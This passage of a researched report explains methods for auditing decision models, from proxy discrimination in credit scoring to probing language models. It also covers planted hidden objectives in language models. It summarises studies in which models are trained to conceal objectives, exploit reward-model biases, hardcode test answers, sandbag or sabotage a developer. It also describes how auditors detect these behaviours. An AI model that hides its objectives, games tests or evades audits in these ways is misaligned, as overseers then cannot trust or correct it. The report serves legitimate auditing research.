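2. Calculate each expression's result for a sample of people whose protected attribute is known, and measure how strongly the two are associated.
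3. Estimate the expression's influence by swapping results between people at random and rerunning the rest of the program.
4. Report the expression if its association and its influence both reach the auditor's thresholds.

The table shows the main expressions in the masked tree.

| Expression | Association with race | Influence on the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Is the postcode b1 or b2? | 1 | 0.5 |
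| Is the applicant keen? | 0 | 0.5 |
| The whole tree | 0 | 0.5 |

The algorithm reports only the postcode question.

Measuring influence on every pair of people in a sample of 1,000 would take a million runs, so the algorithm samples pairs at random. About 740 pairs give 95% confidence that the estimate is within 0.05 of the true value.

Datta and colleagues prove that the algorithm is sound and complete, meaning that it reports every expression that meets both thresholds and no others. Both results depend on their definition, which they acknowledge does not capture all indirect discrimination.

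### What the search found

In one experiment, Datta and colleagues simulated a financial firm trying to find high-income customers without using marital status. They removed marital status from the Adult census data and trained a decision tree to predict income. The search algorithm identified each person's relationship to the householder as a proxy, since it gives nearly the same information as marital status. They deleted that column as well and retrained. The new tree contained a different proxy, which combined age, sex and capital losses. The substitution test is meant to detect this kind of replacement, and the search also identified the features that made it up.

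Researchers tested the algorithm against a known answer by training one decision tree to predict students' grades and another to predict their alcohol use, then inserting the second tree at random positions in the first. The algorithm found the inserted tree every time.

Datta and colleagues also examined a real promotion rule from *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a Supreme Court case about firefighters in New Haven. The rule's overall result had an association of 0.044 with minority status, but its two branches, one for each rank, had associations of 0.051 and 0.060. Every candidate for lieutenant who met the criteria was non-minority. A whole rule can therefore look more neutral than its parts, although the differences here are small and the data cover only 118 people.

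### Removing a proxy

If someone judges a proxy use unacceptable, a second algorithm removes it by replacing part of the program with a constant. It tries replacing the offending expression and others close to it. Among the replacements that bring the association or the influence below the threshold, it chooses the one that reduces accuracy least, then searches the program again. Each replacement makes the program smaller, so the process must end, and Datta and colleagues prove that no unacceptable proxy use above the thresholds remains.

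In the masked tree, the algorithm could replace the postcode question with a fixed "no". The bank would then accept keen applicants from every area. If 80% of them took the loan, it would have 40 white and 40 Black borrowers instead of 40 and 5. A fixed "yes" would remove the proxy just as well, but the bank would then lend only to people who didn't much want a loan. The algorithm therefore needs to measure how useful the model is as well as how much it uses the proxy.

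In the experiment with planted proxies, the repaired model's agreement with the original model fell in proportion to the proxy's influence, so removing a minor proxy changed few predictions.

### What the search can miss

The search needs a sample that includes the protected attribute, as well as a cooperative owner. Datta and colleagues suggest that auditors infer the attribute where it wasn't recorded, but errors in the inferred labels would distort the measured associations. The search will also miss a proxy if the sample lacks the association between the proxy and the protected attribute that exists among real applicants. A human reviewer can dismiss false alarms but won't see a proxy that the search failed to report.

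Proxies made of many weak parts are also hard to find. Suppose a score adds up twenty equally weighted inputs, each with a squared correlation of only 0.08 with race, and the inputs are correlated with each other only through race. The score's squared correlation with race is then about 0.64. Datta's algorithm can test sums of several terms, but twenty terms have about a million possible combinations. In a decision tree, the algorithm does not combine separate weak expressions.

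*Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* solves much of this problem for linear models. Its method can include any fraction of each term, so a candidate proxy has the form

*P* = *α*₁*β*₁*X*₁ + … + *α*ₙ*β*ₙ*X*ₙ, with each *α* between 0 and 1

where the *β*s are the model's own weights. Association is the squared correlation between *P* and the protected attribute, and influence is the variance of *P* divided by the variance of the model's output. Instead of testing combinations one at a time, the method uses optimisation to look for the most influential *P* that meets the association threshold. A fast approximate version can establish that a model has no such proxy, but it sometimes raises false alarms.

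### Reading a trait from a neural network

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which computes a new list of activations from the previous one. Datta and colleagues note that a deep network could be written as a program for their search, but the program would be prohibitively large. A network can also represent a trait such as race as a pattern across thousands of activations, so there may be no single activation that stands for it.

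Auditors can look for such a pattern with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a trait from a layer's activations. They run the network on applicants whose race they know, train the probe on some of them and test it on the rest. If the probe does much better than chance, race can be predicted from that layer. *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment* (2026) uses this approach to study how much gender information is present in the output of nine models that turn text into lists of numbers. It trains a classifier to predict gender from their output for biographies, including versions with names, pronouns and other explicit signs of gender removed.

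A probe measures something like association, the first half of Datta's definition. A network given an applicant's name will usually carry some information about race in its activations, but its decision may not depend on that information. An elaborate probe could even learn to predict race from activations that record only the postcode, which is a reason to keep probes simple.

### Changing the trait and watching the decision

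To find out whether the network uses the information, the auditor has to change it and run the network again. One common method starts by averaging the activations for each of two groups, such as applicants with typically Black and typically white names, and subtracting one average from the other. This gives a direction that represents the difference between the groups. The auditor can then shift an applicant's activations along that direction or remove that direction from them.

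Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, remove it by moving everyone to the midpoint between the groups:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v*·*u* − *b*)*u*

Here *v* is the list of activations, *u* is the direction scaled to length 1, *v*·*u* is the applicant's position along it and *b* is the midpoint. If one group averages 3 and the other 7, every applicant ends up at 5, and the rest of the activations stay the same.

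Removing a difference tests whether the network normally relies on it, while adding to the difference tests whether the network would respond to a stronger signal. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026) shows why this distinction matters, using 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that differed only in whether the applicant had a typically Black or white name. Gemma-3-12B, a language model from Google, approved 27.13% of the Black applicants and 27.27% of the white ones. But inside the model, the average difference between the paired activations grew from almost nothing to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last.

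They then added this difference, multiplied by as much as 40, to the activations for 32 white applicants whom the model had approved. In some middle layers, adding the largest multiple turned almost all the approvals into denials. Shifting Black applicants' activations in the opposite direction had little effect. Differences between names from the same racial group, which served as a placebo, were smaller and flipped far fewer decisions.

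Tripathy and Buckmann conclude that auditing outputs is not enough, because the hidden information can still affect decisions. But the natural difference is only about 1% of the size of the activations, so multiplying it by 40 produces a change about 40% as large as the activations. The model can clearly respond to race, but the nearly equal approval rates suggest that it hardly did so on these applications.

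They also tried sparse autoencoders, which break activations into separate features that people can try to label, and found no feature for race. An auditor who relied on them would have missed information that was visible in a simple difference between averages.

A model's estimate of a person's competence is another place to look for a proxy. Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, used statements by experts and novices to build a direction in the models' activations. In a hiring task with 111 résumés, pushing Llama-3-8B's activations towards "novice" cut the share of candidates it would hire from 95.3% to 41.2%. In a separate task with users' questions about their work, the models' internal estimates of expertise varied more with users' demographic details than the reading level of the answers did. The evidence for race and gender differences is uncertain,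 because the paper's text describes them but the caption to its main chart calls them not significant.

### Hiring decisions and the reasons models give

Auditors can also check the reasoning that language models can write out before they decide. Karvonen and Marks tested whether this reasoning revealed the influence of race and gender. They gave models real résumés with only the names changed and instructed them not to discriminate. With simple prompts, the gaps between groups were small. When the prompts included realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points, consistently in favour of Black and female candidates.

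For one model, Claude 4 Sonnet, the researchers examined the 63 résumés on which the decision changed with the candidate's apparent race or gender. None of the model's explanations mentioned race or gender.

Karvonen and Marks then edited four models with public weights. They found the race and gender directions using a separate set of artificial examples and moved every candidate to the midpoint along each direction in every layer. The gaps fell below 2.5 points in all cases and usually below 1. Scores on a general knowledge test dropped by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

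Their most relevant test for proxies used résumés without names. Some listed an alumni group from Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others listed one from Georgetown or Emory. The models favoured candidates from the historically Black colleges. The edit, which the researchers had built from examples that didn't involve these colleges, greatly reduced the gap. This is good evidence that the models were using college largely as a proxy for race rather than for something unrelated, such as prestige. However, the direction may also capture other things that the models associate with race.

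Such edits do not always transfer well. Karvonen and Marks report that the edits in Nguyen and Tan's *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions* (2025) removed only about half the bias in two smaller models and worked poorly when the prompt's wording changed.

Karvonen and Marks checked the reasoning of commercial models but could edit only open ones, so they did not show that an internal method found what the same model's explanation had left out. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) helps close this gap. Its method needs only black-box access. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors that might affect decisions. The method then creates pairs that differ in one factor and compares the tested model's decisions. It reports factors that have a significant effect but that the tested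 model cites in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the applicant belonged to a minority religion, but mentioned religion in only 12.4% of the cases where it changed the decision. The method also found unmentioned effects that nobody had specified in advance, including a preference for formal writing. When the researchers secretly instructed a model to be biased, the method detected the bias in 34 of 40 cases.

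Using the same résumés as Karvonen and Marks, Arcuschin and colleagues found preferences that went unmentioned in the explanations of two models the pair had edited. Gemma-3-12B favoured candidates with African American names by 3.3 points, and Gemma-3-27B favoured women by 5. The two studies suggest that internal edits can remove influences that explanations omit. But in both, researchers first found the influence by comparing decisions, and the internal work helped show where it came from.

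A model's stated reasons can also be made up. *Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) took 8,373 real mortgage applications from areas with large minority populations and copied each one, replacing the area's details with those of a mostly white area of similar income. Four small language models judged both versions. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in denial rates, 20.6 points. It denied 54.7% of applications from Hispanic areas of New York and 34.0% of their copies. A finance model cited credit history in 52.6% of its denials for Black areas of Georgia and 45.9% for the matching white areas, although the applications contained no credit history.

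Another model, Mistral-7B, denied both versions at almost the same rate. But among New York applications that it denied in both versions, it gave "other" as a reason 51.3% of the time for Hispanic areas and 7.7% for white ones. A comparison of decisions alone would have missed this. The prompts stated each area's minority percentage and omitted much of what a lender would know, so the effects may be larger than they would be in practice. Agarwal and colleagues did not look inside the models, but they suggest probes as a next step.

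Researchers have begun to trace these preferences to training. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) compared ten models before and after the training that adapts them to human preferences. After this training, the models showed stronger preferences for women and Black candidates and a larger penalty for disabled candidates. In the later layers of one model, Olmo-3-32B, the training shifted the contributions of gender and race in favour of women and Black candidates, and the contribution of disability slightly against disabled candidates.

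Results from auditing one model may not hold for its successor. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models and found that OpenAI's models favoured white candidates by 2.12 points in 2023 and Black candidates by 0.61 points in 2024, and showed no significant gap in 2026.

### Who decides whether a proxy is acceptable

None of these methods can determine whether using a proxy is wrong. Datta and colleagues leave that to a "normative judgement oracle", in practice a person or committee that examines each reported proxy. In their experiment on students' grades, the algorithm reported study time as a proxy for alcohol use. They considered this acceptable because study time is plainly relevant to grades. In another experiment, a model for targeting credit card advertisements used the number of children in a family as a proxy for health, which they thought might be inappropriate. They were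 more comfortable with a similar model's use of income as a proxy.

The choice of thresholds is a matter of judgement too. Datta and colleagues expect compliance teams that include lawyers, ethicists and engineers to do the work. Those teams usually work for the company under review, so they may be too ready to accept a business reason for a profitable proxy. The method for linear regression lets a reviewer exempt an input in advance because the business needs it. In one of the two policing datasets studied, the strongest remaining proxy was much weaker after such an exemption. If a regulator let the company choose the exemptions, the company would be making much of the decision itself.

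Reviewers of a decision tree can read the expression they have to judge, but reviewers of a neural network may have only a direction across thousands of activations and evidence that changing it alters decisions. Karvonen and Marks remove the influence of race and gender everywhere, so they don't have to judge each use. This suits a hiring rule that forbids any use of either. Other cases need more judgement. Arcuschin and colleagues found that three models approved more loans when applicants appeared proficient in English. A lender might argue that proficiency helps borrowers understand the terms, while a regulator might see it as a proxy for national origin.

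## Audits of language models trained with hidden objectives

Karvonen and Marks knew which traits to look for before they examined a model's activations, because employers may not use race or gender in hiring. An auditor of a general-purpose assistant has no such list and has to guess the objective before testing for it. The assistant might promote one company's products, flatter its users or give some of them worse advice.

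It is also hard to know whether such an audit has worked, because auditors who find nothing in an ordinary model may have missed a hidden objective. Researchers therefore plant an objective in a model and check the answers of auditors who have not been told what it is. They call such a model a model organism, by analogy with the flies and mice that biologists study.

### The 2025 auditing game

Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, described a test of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025). Developers often train an assistant to give answers that score highly with a second model, called a reward model. The reward model only approximates what people want, so it has biases that an assistant can exploit. Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. *The Model Organism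 Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) calls this objective reward-model sycophancy.

Suppose that a reward model gives slightly higher scores to poems that mention the sea, answers that end with a question and computer code with long variable names. An assistant trained to exploit these biases will pick up all three habits. Each habit is harmless and common in ordinary assistants, but together they serve an objective the developer would forbid, which is to get high scores from the reward model whether or not this helps the user. The habits are proxies, like the lender's permitted inputs. An auditor who reported only that the model tends to mention the sea would have found one proxy and missed the objective.

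A version of the substitution test could show whether a model pursues high scores or only has three fixed habits. The auditor would tell the model about another bias of the reward model and check whether its answers changed. They would stay the same if the model had only the fixed habits, but if it pursued high scores, it would probably start exploiting the new bias too.

Four teams investigated Marks's model without knowing its objective, and three of them identified it. According to Szablewski and colleagues, teams did this by inspecting which features of a sparse autoencoder were active. Tripathy and Buckmann used the same kind of tool and found no feature for race, so it may miss some objectives.

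Auditing games with human teams are hard to repeat because they need skilled people, who cannot play again once they know the answer. Researchers have since replaced the human teams with language models that act as investigators. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that one such investigator, which holds hundreds of conversations with a model in parallel, found seven of ten planted behaviours.

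### Fifty-six models and an automated investigator

In a larger test, *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. Some, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts, as when a model subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions.

The researchers made four versions of each model, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting a behaviour with two ways of training the model to conceal it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The second method was inspired by the 2025 game.

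Many of these models admitted to the behaviour when asked. To make them harder to audit, the researchers collected the admissions and had another model rewrite them without the revealing parts. They trained half the models to imitate the rewritten answers and the other half with KTO, which also penalises the original admissions. The KTO models admitted to the behaviour less.

The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned each model until it had written 25,000 tokens (words or parts of words), then made ten predictions about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any of the ten was right. This is a generous standard, since a real auditor with one correct prediction would also have up to nine false ones to rule out. The researchers ran the investigator 16 times on each combination of model and tool set.

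| What the investigator had besides ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many varied prompts that make the model write a user's message | 53.2% |
| Many varied openings that the model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Replies steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

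The best tool removes the chat format and gives the model plain text to continue. A model that has learned to conceal something when it answers as an assistant may still reveal it when it continues a document. The technique depends on a second language model to write varied openings. When the investigator had to write its own openings, the technique did no better than ordinary chat.

Text continuation was especially good at exposing models trained on documents, succeeding on 87% of those with the weaker concealment training and 83% of those with the stronger. This is unsurprising, because these models learned to produce documents that describe their own behaviour. Text continuation helped only modestly with models trained on demonstrations, and the gains largely disappeared when those models also had the stronger concealment training.

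The white-box tools included sparse autoencoders, steering and activation oracles (language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations). On document-trained models with the weaker concealment training, these tools raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On the equivalent models trained from demonstrations, the rate stayed at about 34%. On models with the stronger concealment training, the tools lowered the rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

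The models that were hardest to audit combined training on demonstrations with the stronger concealment training. On these models, no tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. Developers do not know which type of model most resembles a future model with a hidden objective, so the overall figure of 58% is a poor forecast of how a real audit would go.

One planted behaviour, like the lender's sorting of applicants, depends on who is asking. The model gave only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. An investigator using ordinary chat rarely discovered this, because the investigator had no reason to claim to work there. But when made to write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The investigator then compared how the model treated people from different companies, and found the behaviour in 15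 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another.

### Why good evidence does not always help

Sheshadri and colleagues also measured how often each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this measure often failed to help the investigator, a problem they call the tool-to-agent gap.

Sometimes the investigator hardly used the tool. It never tried text continuation in two-thirds of the runs where it could have done so without a helper model. When it could choose the opening words of the model's reply, it often chose words the model would probably have produced anyway.

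A tool can also distract investigators from better lines of enquiry. Investigators that read Petri's summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those without them, and half of those with summaries asked about ideas from them, such as self-preservation. They found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for ordinary chat, but strong concern for animal welfare in only 37, compared with 60. Steering towards honesty was worse, because the steered models often admitted to faults they did not have and the investigator pursued those faults.

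Relevant evidence is of little use until the investigator forms the right hypothesis. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that returned the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator went on to ask general questions about puzzles and code. With another model, the investigator saw features about AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and found the model's bias against AI regulation in 8 of 16 runs instead of 1.

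The results may improve with a stronger investigator, since Claude Haiku 4.5 is a small model by current standards.

### Comparing a model with its peers

An auditor could avoid some of this guesswork by looking for whatever makes a model unusual. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, build a shared list of features from the activations of four models, then measure how much of a fifth model's activations the list can account for. If *h* is the fifth model's activations and *Dz* is the best reconstruction from the shared features, the part left over is

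*r* = *h* − *Dz*

Ordinary knowledge of grammar or cooking should mostly fall within *Dz*, because the other models have it too. A planted objective that those models lack should show up in *r*, from which a separate sparse autoencoder extracts features.

Wu and Che planted three objectives in each of two models, Mistral and Qwen. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, defend the ancient theory that planets move in epicycles, or advocate for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. In all six runs, the highest-ranked feature in the remainder matched the planted objective. On Mistral, an ordinary sparse autoencoder ranked its best matching feature twelfth, and a method that compares two models at a time ranked its best ninth.

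Wu and Che also suppressed the six most relevant activation directions while the models wrote their answers. This reduced how often the models expressed the objective from 100% to zero, which is good evidence that the models were using those directions. The answers sometimes became generic, so Wu and Che recommend the method for diagnosis rather than repair.

But the ranking was easier than a blind audit because the researchers already knew which questions to ask. They compared conversations in which the model expressed the objective with conversations in which it did not. A blind auditor would first have to find a topic, such as dessert, on which the model expresses the objective. The method also treats anything shared by all the reference models as normal. If every developer's reward model had the same bias, and every assistant had learned to exploit it, the comparison would not single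 it out.

Wu and Che also applied the method to an objective nobody had planted. Qwen's remainder contained features for emergency powers, restrictions on the media during unrest and similar themes. Suppressing them cut the share of answers that framed social issues in terms of law and order from 100% to 42% on the chosen prompts, and left 100 unrelated answers essentially unchanged. This suggests that the features affect Qwen's answers. Nobody can say whether the method found every such feature, or whether Qwen's developers intended them, because there was no planted objective to compare against.

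### Reading an intention from ordinary answers

A hidden intention may affect a model's wording even when its answers look harmless. Amram (2026), in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions That Prompted Classifiers Miss*, tests whether a base model can detect this. A base model has learned to predict text but has not yet had the training that makes it an assistant. Amram gives it two descriptions of an assistant, *A* and *B*, and calculates how likely it would be to produce an answer *x* under each:

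Λ(*x*) = log *P*(*x* | *A*) − log *P*(*x* | *B*)

A positive value favours *A*. One answer provides little evidence, but the evidence accumulates. If each of 30 answers is 5% more likely under *A*, the whole set is about 4.3 times more likely under *A*.

In the main test, Amram told an assistant that it secretly wanted to harm the user but should behave helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. Filters removed any answer that looked suspicious. Given 30 answers from this assistant and 30 from an ordinary one, the base model ranked the two sets correctly 94% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When asked directly which assistant had written the answers, GPT-4.1 scored 48% and the model that had written them scored 36%.

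The method needs a written hypothesis for each description, so it is better suited to checking a suspicion than to finding one. It also detected an intention that had no visible effect. When Amram gave the secretly harmful assistant opportunities to do harm, a judge found its answers harmful no more often than the ordinary assistant's. In this respect the signal is closer to proxy capacity than to proxy use, because it shows that the answers carry information about an intention, but not that the intention changes what the assistant does for users. Amram put the intention in the assistant's instructions rather than training it in, although a signal of this kind survived when a second model learned from such an assistant's answers.

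### How the auditor's own instructions change the result

When a language model runs an audit, the results depend partly on the instructions it receives. In *Audit tools of the trade*, Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026) used Petri to score, from 1 to 10, how often models cheated on impossible programming tasks. They changed only the background material that the auditing model received.

Giving the auditor a real codebase for inspiration reduced the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 for one pair of auditor and tested model, and from 3.9 to 1.8 for another. The other two pairs scored near the minimum with or without the codebase. Giving the auditor transcripts of the tested model's past attempts at similar tasks raised the score in all four pairs, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.

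Most of the increase remained when Slater and colleagues gave the auditor only the abstract of the research paper behind those tasks, so it probably did not come mainly from learning the model's weaknesses from the transcripts. The abstract presumably gave the auditor a better idea of how to set up a task that invites cheating. Neither the transcripts nor the abstract had a consistent effect on the two other behaviours the researchers studied, and the increase did not recur when they described the cheating differently.

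These models had no planted behaviour, so there was no known answer to show which score was closest to the truth. A developer could choose the background material that produced the lowest score, much as a lender could retrain its model until it got an attribution report it liked. Setting the auditor's instructions in advance would limit this.

### Training models to report their objectives

Auditors could simply ask a model what it is trying to do if its answer were reliable. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) try to make it more reliable by training the model to admit when it has answered a question incorrectly. They wrote 385 school-level questions and made two short conversations from each. The model answers correctly in one and incorrectly in the other, and in both it truthfully states whether its answer was right. None of the examples mentions a hidden objective.

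The researchers then gave GPT-4.1 tasks with a secret second objective. In one, it had to book flights for conference visitors using only American Airlines, even though those flights cost far more, and keep this objective confidential. Before the extra training, the model always denied having a hidden objective when questioned. Afterwards it almost always admitted to one, and it made false admissions in at most 1% of cases where it had none. The F1 score, which combines the share of hidden objectives caught with the share of admissions that were true, rose from 0 to 0.98.

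The model disclosed less about what the objective was. Li and colleagues divided each objective into three details and recovered between 28% and 100% of them, depending on the task. They also gave the model an innocent cover story to use if it accidentally revealed something, but this made no difference in three of the four tasks. The training helps an auditor find the hidden objective, but it did not stop the model from pursuing that objective.

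In these tests, the secret was written in the model's instructions, where the model could refer to it. A model that acquires an objective in training has no such text and may be unable to describe the objective. There is some evidence that models can describe what they learned in training, since many AuditBench models admitted to their planted behaviours before concealment training. In April 2026, Anthropic introduced a related method, introspection adapters, that trains a model to report behaviours it learned during earlier training. Anthropic says the method also works on models trained in very different ways.

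### Whether planted objectives resemble real ones

All these success rates depend on how closely a planted objective resembles one that arises by accident. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) suggest that planted objectives are too easy to find. They ran web text unrelated to the finetuning through models before and after finetuning, and averaged the difference in activations over the first five tokens. In a model trained on false facts about baking, this difference corresponded to words such as "culinary".

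Minder and colleagues gave these differences to an automated investigator and tested it on 33 models. With five questions per model, it identified the general subject of the training for 91% of them. An investigator without the differences managed 39%, even with 50 questions. They attribute the traces to overfitting. If every training example is about baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time. Ordinary training on varied conversations left few traces or none, so a real objective learned that way might be much harder to detect.

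Mixing unrelated text into the training data removed most of the traces in their experiments. However, Szablewski and colleagues found mixing unreliable. Across eight comparisons using activation oracles, it made the planted behaviour harder to find in two, made it easier to find in two and made little difference in four.

One study trained 61 small models to have harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, using seven methods. Models with the same quirk showed it about equally often, so differences in detection came from the training method rather than how obvious the behaviour was. The most realistic method, which builds the quirk into the model's original training data, often produced the hardest models to audit. Models that learned a quirk by imitating another model's answers were also hard to audit. On average, activation oracles identified the quirk 16.3% of the time in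 these models, compared with 41.1% in models trained directly.

Most of the successful results also relied on comparing a model with a version from before the quirk was trained in. Developers of a new model often have no such clean version. The reference models that Wu and Che use are one possible substitute.

There is also evidence that planting an objective can make it artificially hard to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) shows that narrow training can damage a model's general abilities. Researchers had planted a hidden rule in one set of models by training them to imitate one-word answers, "yes" or "no", and the models then gave no reasons when asked to explain a decision. An auditor who failed to find the rule in these models might have found it in a model that could still hold a conversation. When Wang and colleagues retrained 80 of the models with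 a gentler method, the rule tended to become easier to read from the activations of those that recovered most of their general ability.

The researchers also planted three biases in medical models: diagnosing rheumatoid arthritis more often in women, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and choosing lower doses for Asian patients. An automated investigator found the racial bias most often and the age bias least often. It did best on models whose written reasoning mentioned the patient's trait. The relation between general ability and detection was mixed. The racial bias was easier to detect in models that had kept more of their medical knowledge, but the gender bias was harder to detect in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

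The questions put to these medical models stated the trait, so an auditor who suspected racial bias could change the patient's race and compare the answers. None of the planted objectives described here required a model to infer a protected attribute from proxies and then hide that it had done so.

These tests could overstate or understate how hard hidden objectives are to find, depending on how well models conceal them. A model that acquires an objective by accident may not have been trained to hide it, which would make the objective easier to find than those in AuditBench. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's own audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to hide the sabotage. A person working with an automated investigator identified all three saboteurs and did not flag either of two harmless models.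 However, a more capable model might hide its objective better than any model that researchers have trained to hide one.

A model might also have nothing to conceal because it has no description of its own behaviour. *Auditing games for sandbagging*, which concerns models that deliberately underperform on tests, notes that real models might not represent themselves as underperforming on purpose. Methods that encourage honesty would then have less to reveal. The lender's model is an extreme case, because it learned to predict repayment from columns of data and nobody trained it on any sentences about race.

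## Whether the lessons from credit models apply to AI goals

The inference from credit models to AI goals has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A system with a prohibited goal can match a system with only permitted goals on everything the auditor observes.
2. Feature attributions describe which inputs moved an output, not what the output was for.
3. An attribution audit can therefore pass a system that has the prohibited goal.

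The two lenders with identical SHAP reports clearly show that a model can pursue a prohibited objective through proxies that attribution audits miss, but not that this happens often. An auditor could tell the lenders apart by finding out the applicants' race, whereas an auditor of a language model may have nothing similar to look up.

### Two goals that produce the same choices

Inverse reinforcement learning is the problem of inferring an agent's goal from its behaviour. Researchers usually write the goal as a reward function, which gives a number to each state the agent can reach, and the behaviour as a policy, which gives an action for each state. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) and found that many reward functions can fit the same policy.

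Their main theorem appears in a later paper by Amin and Singh (2016), *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A policy is the best one for a reward function *R* exactly when

(*P* − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0 for every action *a*

*P* contains the probabilities of moving between states under the policy, *P*ₐ contains the same probabilities when the agent takes action *a*, *I* is the identity matrix and *γ* is the weight on future rewards. The formula requires that the agent can't do better by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy. Each state and action gives one inequality, and together the inequalities usually leave a region of possible reward functions. A reward of zero everywhere always satisfies them, because every action then earns the same reward.

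Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, since only the units differ. The ambiguity matters when two reward functions lead to the same choices in the environment the auditor has seen but different choices in another.

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) provides a simple example. Brown and Young trained agents in a maze to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The agents gained one point for reaching it and lost 0.1 for every other move. An agent that seeks red things and one that seeks crosses will both take the shortest route, so if the red cross is six moves away, both score 1 − 5 × 0.1 = 0.5.

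| Objects in the maze | Agent that seeks red | Agent that seeks crosses |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | Red cross | Red cross |
| Red cross and black ring | Red cross | Red cross |
| Red ring and blue cross | Red ring | Blue cross |

An auditor could watch the agent in a million mazes of the first two kinds without learning which goal it had, but a few mazes of the third kind would probably show which. A map of the pixels that influenced the agent would not help much in the first maze, since it would probably highlight the cross whichever goal the agent had.

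### When training leaves the wrong goal in place

Goal misgeneralisation occurs when an agent remains competent in new conditions but pursues a goal its developers did not intend. Brown and Young take the term from 2022 and 2023 papers by Langosco, Shah and others.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that ordinary training can leave an agent with a proxy goal when situations that separate that goal from the true one are rare. If only one training maze in 1,000 separates them, and an agent with the proxy goal loses a full point there, its average score falls by only 0.001, so training does little to correct it. The paper proposes minimising the agent's worst shortfall instead of maximising its average score. The full lost point then counts, and the paper proves that this kind of training is robust to the problem.

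Audits that draw test cases from the same source as the training data share this weakness. If one case in 1,000 is a separating case, a random sample of 100 has less than a 10% chance of including any.

Brown and Young wanted to predict which goal an agent would learn. They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 on two objects in sequence, then tested them all on 276 pairs of objects. Shape usually influenced the agents' choices more than colour did. Agents also kept some of their preference for features of the first object after training on the second, even when the second object lacked those features. When the two objects shared a feature, reversing the order of training could change the final preferences considerably.

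A model trained on coloured shapes in a maze is very different from a commercial assistant. But developers also train language models in several stages, and an auditor who examined only the last stage could miss a goal the model learned earlier.

### Why the simplest goal may be the wrong one

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that an auditor cannot identify an agent's goal by choosing the simplest one that fits its behaviour if the agent may be bad at pursuing that goal. They treat behaviour as the product of a reward function and a planner, which turns the reward function into actions. Any reward function can produce any behaviour, given a suitable planner.

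Some of the simplest combinations of reward function and planner are useless as explanations. One pairs a reward of zero with a planner that produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward. Another rewards the agent for doing exactly what it did. Reversing both the reward function and the planner in any sensible explanation also gives an opposite explanation that is about as simple. For example, an insurer that overcharges loyal customers may be trying to make a profit and succeeding, or trying to lose money and failing badly.

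The prices are consistent with both explanations, but we reject the second because of what we already believe about companies. Armstrong and Mindermann call such beliefs normative assumptions and argue that they cannot come from observation alone, however many environments the observer sees.

This argument is less damaging to an audit than it sounds. It concerns human preferences, and its measure of simplicity depends on the choice of programming language. Developers also know something about an AI system's planner, because they designed the training. And an insurer that aims to lose money but reliably does the opposite will set the same prices as one that aims to make money and is good at it, so confusing the two doesn't harm the customer. The explanations that threaten an audit are those that predict the same behaviour during the tests but different behaviour afterwards, as colour and shape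 do.

### Attributions that trace internal concepts

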